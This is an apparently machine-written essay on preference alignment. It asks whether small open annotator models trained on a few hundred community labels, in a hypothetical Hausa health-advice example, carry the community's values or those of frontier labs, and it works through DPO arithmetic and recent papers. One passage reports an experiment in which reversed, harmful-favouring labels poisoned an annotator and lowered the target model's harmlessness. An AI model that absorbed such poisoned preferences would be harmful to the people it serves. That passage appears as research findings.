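# Can small open models let communities align AI to their own values, or do they copy the values of frontier labs?

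## How preference labels shape a model, and what it would mean to democratize them

Preference alignment is the stage of training at which developers teach a language model which of several answers people consider better. The model learns from preference labels, each of which records that a judge chose one answer over another for a given prompt. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, buy these labels in bulk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject (Lambert, 2025), counts a contract of about $500,000 among the smaller ones. Few language communities, clinics or religious bodies can spend that much, so they mostly use models shaped by other people's labels.

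In the last few years, a cheaper method has emerged. A group collects a modest number of labels from its own members, trains a small open-weight model on them (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), and has that model label everything else. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) report that very small models can produce labels that rival human ones. However, both papers used standard English-language datasets, not labels from a community with its own norms. If the method also works for such communities, under-resourced groups could align AI systems to their own values and languages. But the small model might also pass on the preferences of the company that built it and of the English text it learned from, in which case the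 group would be paying to reproduce those preferences under its own name.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions. When Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

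Two further stages account for most of that difference. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts, token by token. In preference tuning, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model what an answer looks like, and preference tuning also teaches it what to avoid.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for training language models on people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors. The team first fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, many of which the contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a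 reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score meant to predict what people prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to push the language model towards answers with high scores. The labels made a large difference. Evaluators preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

As Lambert points out, the "chosen" label in a preference dataset marks an answer only as better than the alternative shown with it. Both answers may be wrong, or both may be fine.

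### One label, worked through

As a running example, a hypothetical health-advice group in northern Nigeria wants an assistant that answers in Hausa. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, but it has comparatively little digital text or labelled data, so researchers call it a low-resource language. The group can afford 500 preference labels, which it collects from its own health workers and the families they visit.

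One of its prompts comes from a mother whose baby is three months old. The weather is hot, and the grandmother wants to give the baby water. A language model writes two answers, which both correctly say that breast milk is enough. Answer A adds a respectful way to explain this to the grandmother. Answer B adds that the decision is the mother's alone and that she owes nobody an explanation. The group's labeller picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference pair.

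Most methods for learning from such a pair start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people will choose one over the other. Writing *x* for the prompt and *r* for the score:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

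Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add an output layer that produces a single number. They then train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labeller's choice. With the scores above and a label for A, that loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller had picked B, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training would have raised B's score relative to A's instead of lowering it.

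Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. The method keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference tuning, the reference model, and compares the two as training proceeds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_w - \beta\,\Delta_l\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

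Here *y_w* is the chosen answer, *y_l* is the rejected one, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the frozen copy. Each Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and the developers average the loss over all pairs. The loss falls as the chosen answer's Δ grows relative to the rejected answer's, so training pushes the model to make the chosen answer more likely compared with the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order produce larger updates.

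In the example of the baby's water, if the reference model gives answer A a log-probability of −42 and answer B one of −38, it is about 55 times as likely to write B (e⁴ ≈ 55). The model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. Partway through training, it gives A −40 and B −39. A has gained 2 and B has lost 1, so with β at 0.1 the bracket comes to 0.3 and the loss has fallen to 0.55. Yet the model is still 2.7 times as likely to write B as A. The loss tracks how far the model has moved from the reference model, so a model that started far from the community's preference can move a good distance towards it and still favour the other answer.

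Where it ends up follows from another formula that Rafailov and colleagues use. The best model under their objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score, which for two answers gives:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

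If 69% of the group's members would choose A, the gap in scores is 0.8. With β at 0.1, the factor on the right is about 3,000, and the fully trained model favours A by 55 to 1. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 5, and the model still favours B by 11 to 1. Both cases use the same labels from the same people. The group's preferences determine the gap in scores, the developers choose β, and pretraining and fine-tuning set the starting odds.

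### How much of a model's values the labels can set

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning and preference tuning each shape a model's values. They trained base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, saving copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. For each question, they collected five answers and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

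Most of the change in the models' stances came from fine-tuning on examples, and it happened quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral stance barely changed and that of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. They attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to give non-committal answers, which passed from one company's model to another's through the examples, before any preference labels were used.

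Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, moved the stances less. On abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO shifted no stance by more than 0.13. SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the changes from standard preference data as minimal is a little strong. They attribute the small shifts to the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets, which usually express nearly the same values, so the label carries almost no information about values. When the team built synthetic pairs whose answers took clearly different positions, preference tuning did reshape the model's stances, by amounts that depended on the algorithm.

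Some of the Hausa group's 500 labels can therefore be much more useful than others. A label on the grandmother pair gives information about a norm, but if two answers treat the grandmother identically and one is better spelled, the label only gives information about spelling.

### Labels from people and labels from models

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten, while a label from a large AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, the group's 500 labels would cost $500 to $5,000. Labeling each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts once would cost $33,000 to $330,000 with human labelers and under $330 with a large model.

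The gap explains why so much of the field now uses AI feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first large documented case. Its developers wrote a list of principles, had a language model compare two answers using a principle from the list, and then trained on the model's choices as if people had made them. A model used this way is a prompted judge, which follows written instructions but has not been trained on labels from the group it is judging for. Many open-weight assistants have learned from such judges. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined four chat models, three of which got their preference labels from GPT-4. Such labels are borrowed labels, meaning that they were made by another company's model or for another population and then reused. Local labels come from members of the community the model is meant to serve.

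Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels, which come from models, have low noise and high bias. Noise is variation in the labels for similar cases, because people are inconsistent or disagree. It tends to average out as labels accumulate. Bias is a consistent error in one direction. If a judge prefers answer B's tone whenever family authority comes up, training on ten thousand of its labels will instill that preference more firmly than training on a hundred.

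Tao and Li place small annotator models, fine-tuned on human labels, between human labelling and labelling by very large models. In the Hausa case, the group would first train a small open-weight model on its 500 pairs. It would then have a language model write two answers to each of, say, 20,000 further prompts. This step is cheap; as Afzali and colleagues note, the labels have always been the expensive part. The small model would label all 20,000 pairs, and the group would use them to tune the target model, the usually larger model that will talk to mothers. The final dataset would contain 40 labels from the small model for every label from a person.

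### Three meanings of "democratize"

In a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues describe whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. Their labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled the edge cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list whose first entries were its own employees. One remedy the researchers suggest is a model that different groups can easily fine-tune to represent themselves.

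Ryan and colleagues also note that pretraining data is largely whatever the internet holds, but developers choose the prompts, who gives feedback and who writes the examples. In the open models the researchers studied, the alignment process as a whole moved survey answers towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, China and Jordan.

Cheap local labelling looks like an answer to this, and "democratizing" is the natural word for it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the word: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. The paper argues that the first three amount to better access, which can conflict with influence because a public that had a say might vote to restrict a technology. Research papers seldom say which meaning they intend.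 *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, among papers on language processing and machine learning that use the term in this way, 59% do not say how the democratizing would happen and 75% do not say what it is for. Those that do give a goal mostly name access and use.

For preference labels, three senses need separating.

The first is access, which means the group can afford to use the method. The Hausa group has access once it can download a small model, rent a computer for a weekend and pay for 500 labels.

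Authority, unlike access, means that the community decides which norms the model learns. If a foreign donor's engineer writes the labelling instructions, chooses the prompts and rules on hard cases, the community has access but very little authority. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) takes the demanding view that effective democratization requires both democratic governance and democratic alignment, with tools as support.

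The last sense is behaviour, meaning that the finished model acts as the community wants. A group can have full authority over its labels and still end up with a model that tells mothers they owe nobody an explanation, as the arithmetic with β at 0.5 showed. Conversely, a company that consulted no one might ship a Hausa assistant whose answers the community happens to like. The community would then have the behaviour it wanted but no way to change it when its views changed.

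### Copying and merely agreeing

A high rate of agreement with a community's labels doesn't show that a small model has learned the community's values rather than copied a frontier lab's. Suppose the group sets aside 1,000 pairs, collects its members' majority verdict on each, and finds that its annotator agrees with 88% of the verdicts. Hausa-speaking families and the staff of an American or Chinese company agree about many things, such as that a clear answer is better than a muddled one and that nobody should recommend a dangerous dose. Say they agree on 850 of the 1,000 pairs. An annotator that reproduced the supplier's preferences exactly would then score 85%. The one that scored 88% may have been right on all 850 of those pairs and on only 30 of the 150 where the two sides differ.

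An annotator can therefore agree closely with the community while copying a supplier's model, or agree closely with that model without copying it. To distinguish these cases, we need to know whether the annotator's labels would change if the community's preferences changed, or if the group had started from another supplier's model.

The group can test how much the annotator's judgments depend on the community's labels and how much on the supplier's base model. To test the labels, it trains a second annotator from the same base model on labels that express the opposite norm. It can create these without finding a second community by reversing the labels on training pairs where both answers are equally accurate and differ only in the norm at stake. It leaves the other labels unchanged so that the second annotator still learns to prefer accurate advice. To test the base model, it keeps the original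 500 labels and swaps the model, for instance Google's Gemma for Alibaba's Qwen. In each test, it counts how many of the contested pairs receive a different label. Because training involves chance, it should also retrain once with only the random seed changed and use the resulting difference as a baseline.

| Community's labels reversed | Base model swapped | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's labels change | Labels barely change | The annotator follows the community |
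| Labels barely change | Labels change | The annotator copies its supplier |
| Labels change | Labels change | Both influences are at work |
| Labels barely change | Labels barely change | The annotator follows something the suppliers share |

In the last row, the annotator's labels stay the same whichever company's model it is built from, and also when the community's preferences are reversed. Those labels probably come from something the models have in common, such as the English-language internet text they were all trained on, though their consistency can be mistaken for freedom from any one company's influence. Reversing the community's preferences is the more informative experiment because switching between companies' models cannot reveal a preference that all of them share.

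The same test applies to the target model, using its answers instead of the annotator's labels. The target model could fail even if the annotator passes, because its answers also depend on the odds it gave them before preference training.

### The case in six premises

The claim that small open models let communities align AI to their own values can be true only if six separate premises are all true. Each is listed here with the Hausa group's version.

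1. A small annotator can replace most human labels. After training on 500 local labels, it can label thousands of further pairs about as usefully as the group's own members would.

2. Its labels follow the community rather than the supplier. On contested pairs they change when the community's preferences change, and largely hold when the group swaps the base model.

3. The candidate answers include what the community wants. On most prompts that matter, at least one of the two answers is one that the families and health workers would be glad to receive, so that choosing it teaches the right thing.

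4. The annotator can read the language. It judges what a Hausa answer says, and does not fall back on length, layout or resemblance to translated English.

5. The people giving labels can speak for the community. Those who supply the 500 labels have some claim, by representativeness or by mandate, to decide for Hausa-speaking families how an assistant should talk about a grandmother's wishes.

6. The group can measure success. It has some way to find out whether the finished assistant behaves as the community wants, by a yardstick that does not itself carry the supplier's preferences.

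The three senses of "democratize" depend on the premises to different degrees. Cheaper access requires only replacing human labels. Authority depends mainly on the standing of the labellers, though authority over labels means little if the labels don't affect the model. A model that behaves as the community wants requires all of the first five premises, and without the sixth, neither the community nor its critics could tell whether the model behaves that way.

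## Small models as annotators

The practice of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one grew out of the problem of how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied this by having a weak model, standing in for the human supervisor, label data for a stronger one. According to Tao and Li, the work covered simple tasks such as classification and training reward models, and the strong models performed noticeably worse than ones trained on human labels.

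Tao and Li used the same arrangement to reduce human labelling. Their target was a larger model that writes full answers. Their experiment is the main evidence for the premise that a small model's labels can replace most human labels.

### An annotator with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li used HH-RLHF, an English dataset for which Anthropic had crowd workers pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers. They dropped the longest examples, which left about 100,000 training pairs. They kept the human labels for some of these pairs and hid them for the rest.

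Their smallest annotator was OPT-125M, a model that Meta released in 2022, with about one 1,400th of GPT-3's parameters. They fine-tuned it on the chosen answers in the labelled part, saved a copy, and then ran DPO on the labelled pairs. To label a new pair, they scored each answer by how far DPO had moved its log-probability:

$$r_w(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\ln \pi_w(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

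Here π_w is the annotator after DPO and π_w^SFT is the saved copy. This quantity is called DPO's implicit reward. The answer with the higher score gets the "chosen" label.

Suppose the Hausa group trains an annotator this way and shows it the two answers about the baby's water. The saved copy gives answer A a log-probability of −60 and answer B −55. After DPO, the annotator gives them −57 and −54. A has gained 3 and B has gained 1, so with β at 0.1 their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, and the annotator labels A as better. It would still be about 20 times as likely to write B as A. A model that writes poorly, or has the wrong writing habits, can therefore still label usefully.

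Tao and Li then fine-tuned a larger target model on the answers that the annotator had chosen, and ran DPO on the annotator's labels. For comparison, they trained an identical target model on the same pairs with the hidden human labels restored. They scored the finished models with a reference reward model, a separate reward model built on Mistral-7B that served as the yardstick of quality. With OPT-1.3B as the target, Tao and Li obtained these scores:

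| Source of the labels | Average reference score of the target model |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 4.52 |

The small annotator's labels also did slightly better than human labels for larger OPT models and for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Each standard deviation was therefore roughly 0.35, more than twice the difference between the averages. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, its verdicts were also about evenly split. These results are stronger evidence that the small model's labels matched the human ones on these measures than that they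 did better.

GPT-4 was by far the most capable annotator in the comparison, but its labels produced the lowest score. It was only prompted to judge, whereas the other three models had been trained on thousands of these crowd workers' choices. The margin is again small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the size of a trained annotator seems to matter little. Afzali and colleagues found that an annotator with 7 billion parameters agreed with human labels 65.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one with 0.5 billion.

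Tao and Li also cut the human-labelled share of the data to one sixteenth, and the target model still scored close to a model trained on human labels. One sixteenth of 100,000 pairs is 6,250 labels, over twelve times as many as the Hausa group can afford.

### Labels that went against the human choice

OPT-125M's labels agreed with the crowd workers' on 60.6% of pairs, which is close to the rate of about 63% at which people labelling this dataset agree with one another. Still, this means that two target models can score about the same even though the labels they were trained on differ on about two pairs in five.

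Tao and Li found that the annotator mostly departed from the human choice when the two answers were close in quality. When they had GPT-4 judge the same pair ten times, it gave its majority verdict 84% of the time on pairs where the annotator and the humans agreed, and 66% of the time where they disagreed. They also reversed 39.4% of the human labels at random to match the annotator's rate of agreement, and the target model's score dropped to 3.91. Bad labels therefore do lower the reference score, but much less when the mistakes fall on close pairs.

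For a community with its own norms, those close pairs may be the ones that matter. Both answers about the baby's water are accurate and clearly written, so a measure of general quality would probably score them about equally. An annotator could pick the answer the families would reject in every such pair, and the reference score would stay almost unchanged.

Tao and Li draw a more favourable conclusion from the disagreements. They trained a target model only on the labels that contradicted the human choice, and it still scored 1.79 points higher than the untuned model. The reference reward model also rated the annotator's choice above the human one on 44.3% of the disputed pairs, which they take as a sign that a weak model can sometimes judge better than people. However, it rated the human choice higher on more than half of those pairs.

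The gain of 1.79 is harder to interpret. The untuned model, a raw text predictor, scored about 2.2, and its training included fine-tuning on the answers the annotator picked. Those answers scored 5.17 on average, and the ones it rejected scored 5.53. A model that learned to imitate either set would improve a great deal, regardless of which answers the annotator preferred.

In a control experiment, Tao and Li reversed the human labels on the same share of pairs, chosen at random, and trained a model in the same way. It ended 0.69 points below the untuned model, so fine-tuning does not guarantee a gain. But this control does not measure what fine-tuning adds, because its DPO stage trained the model much more strongly toward worse answers. Across the whole dataset, the answers that people chose scored 5.77 on average and the ones they rejected scored 4.23, so reversing labels at random teaches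 a model to avoid clearly better answers. That could easily have wiped out an earlier improvement. In the disputed pairs, the gap was only 0.36, so DPO had little difference in quality to learn from.

Tao and Li do not report the target model's score after fine-tuning and before DPO. They show that leaving out fine-tuning lowers the final score by 1.01 points with the annotator's labels and by 0.86 with human labels. A large part of the 1.79 points therefore probably comes from learning to write like an assistant, so the figure is poor evidence that the contradicting labels were good.

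Results from Afzali and colleagues show the same problem more clearly. They trained annotators by Tao and Li's method on 30% of a filtered version of HH-RLHF and measured how often the annotators agreed with the human labels on the rest. OPT-125M agreed on 52.1% of pairs and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B on 52.6%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. They then measured how often a reference reward model scored the target model's answer higher after preference tuning than before. For OPT-13B, the rate was 56.7% with the annotator's labels and 56.9% with human labels. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 81.4% and 78.8%. If labels that match human choices only slightly more often than chance produce scores about as high as human labels do, the reference score cannot show whether a model has learned what the human labellers prefer.

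### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali and colleagues trained the annotator as an ordinary reward model instead of relying on DPO's implicit reward. This raised OPT-125M's agreement with human labels to 63.8% and cut training time by about half. They also stopped treating every label as equally reliable, after their first experiments showed that a target model often learned more from the 30% of labels on which the annotator was most confident than from all of them.

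Choosing a cut-off in advance is difficult, so their method keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by a weight:

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_{+} - s_{-}) - 0.5\big)$$

*s*₊ and *s*₋ are the annotator's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. With a gap of 1.0, σ is 0.731 and the weight is 0.46. With a gap of 0.1, σ is 0.525 and the weight is 0.05. Other things being equal, the target model therefore learns about nine times as much from a pair with the larger gap as from one with the smaller gap.

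In the main comparison with DPO, confidence weighting produced better average results than either human labels or unweighted labels. In the best-known result, a target model trained with confidence weighting used human labels for 20% of the data, the smallest share tested, and beat the same model before preference tuning on 70.3% of prompts. A model trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels did so on 69.7%. Both figures come from single runs. In the main DPO experiments, results varied between thirds of the test set with a standard deviation of one to five points, so a difference of 0.6 points amounts to a tie.

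A tie at a fifth of the labelling cost would still be a considerable saving, but a fifth of this dataset is a lot of labels. Afzali and colleagues put it at 34,000 human labels, though their own count of 70,781 pairs after filtering would make it about 14,000. That is 28 to 68 times the Hausa group's 500 labels. Afzali and colleagues judged 10% of the filtered data, or about 7,000 labels, to be insufficient. With that amount, their OPT-125M annotator agreed with human choices on 56.7% of the combined helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

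With confidence weighting, the target model also learns little from close pairs. Suppose the Hausa annotator separates a safe dose from a dangerous one by a gap of 1.0, and the two ways of speaking about the grandmother by a gap of 0.1. The target model will then learn the medical lesson strongly and the local norm hardly at all. Giving uncertain labels less weight is sensible for a company that wants a generally helpful assistant, but a community may need to concentrate its labels on the pairs where the annotator is least sure. A confident annotator can also disagree with people. One of the disputed pairs that Afzali and colleagues print is about avoiding taxes, and there the annotator contradicted the human label with a weight of 0.9999.

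An annotator is also less reliable on answers unlike those it trained on. When Afzali and colleagues had the annotator judge new answers that the target model wrote during training, the target model beat its starting version on only 55.1% of HH-RLHF prompts. It did so on 85.3% when a ready-made reward model of similar size replaced the annotator. They attribute the difference to the new answers being unlike those in the labelled data. The Hausa group could reduce this problem by collecting its 500 labels on answers from the same models that will write the other 20,000 pairs.

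### Five hundred labels and a linear probe

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) work at the Hausa group's scale. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input.

As a model processes a prompt and an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Galatolo and Beloucif record the activations *h* at the last token of the answer, from layers just past the middle of the model. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is of the "chosen" kind:

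$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

They fit *w* and *b* on up to 500 labelled pairs, which takes under a minute on one graphics processor. To label a new pair, they pick the answer with the higher probability. Since σ always rises with its input and *b* is the same for both answers, they pick A when *w* · (*h*_A − *h*_B) is positive. They need the 500 labels only to find one direction in the model's activations, and can then use the probe to label 50,000 pairs.

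A probe can find a preference only if the model's activations already represent the difference between the two answers. If the model represents a respectful reply to a grandmother differently from a brusque one, a few hundred labels may be enough to locate that difference, but the labels cannot add a distinction that the model lacks.

Galatolo and Beloucif compared the probe with prompted judges on three English datasets. HH-RLHF has human labels, while GPT-4 supplied the labels for Nectar and UltraFeedback. The figures show how often each annotator agreed with the dataset's label, where guessing would give 50%:

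| Annotator | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, prompted | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 48.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 48.7% | 66.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B, prompted | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B with a probe, 500 labels | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |

The two smallest prompted judges performed at about chance. Automatically rewriting the instructions, over 300 attempts, changed Qwen 3 0.6B's score by no more than 0.2 points. But a probe on the same model did clearly better than chance on all three datasets, so the model's activations contained information about the preferences that its written verdicts did not. Fine-tuning the model as a classifier on the same 500 labels did better than the probe on Nectar but worse on the other two datasets.

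The larger prompted judges did very well on the two datasets labeled by GPT-4 but no better than chance on HH-RLHF, which has human labels. Noise in HH-RLHF could explain the gap, though the probe reached 57% to 62% on the same dataset. It could also be that large models judge responses more like GPT-4 than like these crowd workers. If so, a group that prompts a capable model to label for it will get labels that are consistent and look expert but may poorly match its members' own choices.

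Using DPO on HH-RLHF, Galatolo and Beloucif compared target models trained on 50,000 probe labels with ones trained directly on the 500 human labels used to train the probe. The probe-labeled version won more comparisons for four of five models, although for Gemma 3 4B the margin was only 38.0% to 37.6%. Direct training still lost for four of the five models when given 1,000 human labels, but won for all five with 2,500. This suggests that using the probe with 500 human labels is about as effective as training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500.

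The abstract describes the method as competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many labels. That claim relies heavily on results from IPO, a variant of DPO meant to prevent overfitting. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, Galatolo and Beloucif also trained models on randomly assigned labels, and in all ten IPO comparisons these models won more often than the models trained on the probe's labels. The quality of the labels therefore does not explain why the IPO models scored well on those two datasets. With DPO, the probe's labels beat random ones in 13 of 15 comparisons across the three datasets, so the more modest estimate is safer.

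Another prompted model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged these contests. Its successor of the same size, Qwen 3 14B, agreed with HH-RLHF's human labels 47.2% of the time in the table above. Galatolo and Beloucif designed their method because model judges have biases, and they acknowledge the tension in using one to evaluate it. They also had four people recruited on campus compare 250 pairs of answers, and the results pointed in broadly the same direction as the model's verdicts.

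### Local preferences before and after alignment

Galatolo and Beloucif's most suggestive finding comes from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in diverse populations that also records each person's background. They grouped its conversations by participants' location and age, then compared the activations that chosen and rejected answers produced in models at different stages of training.

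For the standard English datasets, the centres of the two groups of activations were already separate in pretrained models, and alignment moved them up to 40% further apart. For PRISM, the centres were also separate in the pretrained model, but in the finished assistant the distance between them had shrunk considerably or disappeared. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that a model aligned to one set of preferences becomes unable to tell a different set apart, and is therefore a poor judge for people outside the mainstream.

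If that is right, the Hausa group should build its annotator from a pretrained base model rather than the chat version, which most people would choose first. It would also mean that a company's alignment can affect a community's annotator even if nobody copies the company's labels.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. It is based on the distance between the centres of two heavily overlapping clouds of points, and the significance tests cover only the standard datasets. Distance is also an imprecise predictor of probe accuracy. On the standard datasets, alignment increased the distance substantially, but probe accuracy mostly changed by less than three points. The reduced distance on PRISM might make similarly little difference. Researchers could settle the question by training the same probe on each group's PRISM labels before and after alignment and publishing the accuracies.

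### One hundred labels and a start from other languages

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of local labels further, to 100, and do without an annotator. They first train the target model on preference pairs in other languages, in a way that prepares it to learn a new language quickly. The technique is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, and it minimizes this loss:

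$$\mathcal{L}_M(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\omega - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau);\,\tau\big)\Big]$$

Here ω is the model's parameters, τ is a language, ℒ is the ordinary preference loss in that language and α is the training step size. Ordinary multilingual training would minimize the average of ℒ(ω; τ), the model's current loss, while MAML minimizes the loss the model would have after a trial step in each language. Lin and colleagues pick a language, take a trial step on a few of its pairs, test the result on fresh pairs in the same language, and adjust the starting point so that the next trial step works better. After several hundred rounds, they adapt the model to the target language by running DPO on its 100 pairs.

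With Gemma 3 270M and 100 preference pairs in Kannada, a language of southern India, the adapted model's answers beat the untrained model's 78% of the time. The rate was 57% for ordinary multilingual training followed by the same adaptation, and 59% for DPO on the 100 pairs alone. In the same order, the rates for Indonesian were 77%, 64% and 49%. The advantage was smaller for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, whose rates for Catalan were 56%, 54% and 50%.

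The experiments with 100 labels started from a model trained on 12,000 preference pairs in each of four Romance languages. A model can learn only a limited amount from 100 pairs, so much of the finished model's behaviour must come from the Romance-language pairs. The Hausa group would be taking most of its model's preferences from other languages and correcting them with a small number of its own.

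Whether that is a problem depends on how much preferences differ between languages, and these data may hide the difference. Lin and colleagues took most of their pairs from Okapi, a multilingual collection derived from Alpaca, the synthetic instruction set that Bhatia and colleagues used. The pairs in different languages are therefore probably about similar requests and reward similar answers. When French was the target, it made no clear difference whether the model had prepared on Romance languages, on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the starting point transfers broadly, but it would also happen if the pairs in every language rewarded much the same kind of answer.

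The evaluation cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The judge was a reward model that Lin and colleagues had trained on the full preference dataset, so a high score means a model has learned that dataset's preferences. The experiments don't show how closely those preferences match those of people in Karnataka or Catalonia.

### Whether the labels steer the model

The experiments described so far mostly test whether cheap labels produce a good assistant. Two smaller experiments by Afzali and colleagues come close to the reversal test in the previous section, which checks whether the annotator's labels would change if the community's preferences changed.

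In one experiment, they varied the mix of human labels used to train the annotator, but kept the pairs it then labeled evenly split between helpfulness and harmlessness. When 80% of the training labels concerned harmlessness instead of half, the target model's harmlessness score rose by 1.1 points and its helpfulness score fell by 3.1. When 80% concerned helpfulness, harmlessness fell by 4.4 points and helpfulness rose by 3.5. In the other experiment, they included reversed labels in the annotator's training data, each marking a harmful answer as the better one. As the share of reversed labels rose from 5% to 20%, the annotator chose harmful answers more often, and the target model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

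The preferences of whoever supplies the labels pass through a small annotator into a larger model, at least for a contrast as broad as helpful versus harmless. This is the best support in these studies for the premise that the labels follow the community. But the influence of a careless or malicious minority of labellers would pass through in the same way. In both experiments, results from the confidence-weighted method mostly moved less than those from Tao and Li's, which protects a model against bad labels but would also weaken the effect of unusual ones.

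These tests have limits for a group like the Hausa one. The annotators trained on far more than 500 labels. The second experiment used harmful answers that a reward model could tell from harmless ones by a wide margin, while two polite and accurate replies about a grandmother would be harder to tell apart. The experiments also varied the labels but not the base model, so they cannot show how much of its maker's outlook an annotator retains. Tao and Li did replace OPT-125M with two other small models, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, and the target models scored about as well as those trained on human labels. But they compared only the finished models' scores and did not count how many contested pairs received a different label.

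### Tests on a community's own labels

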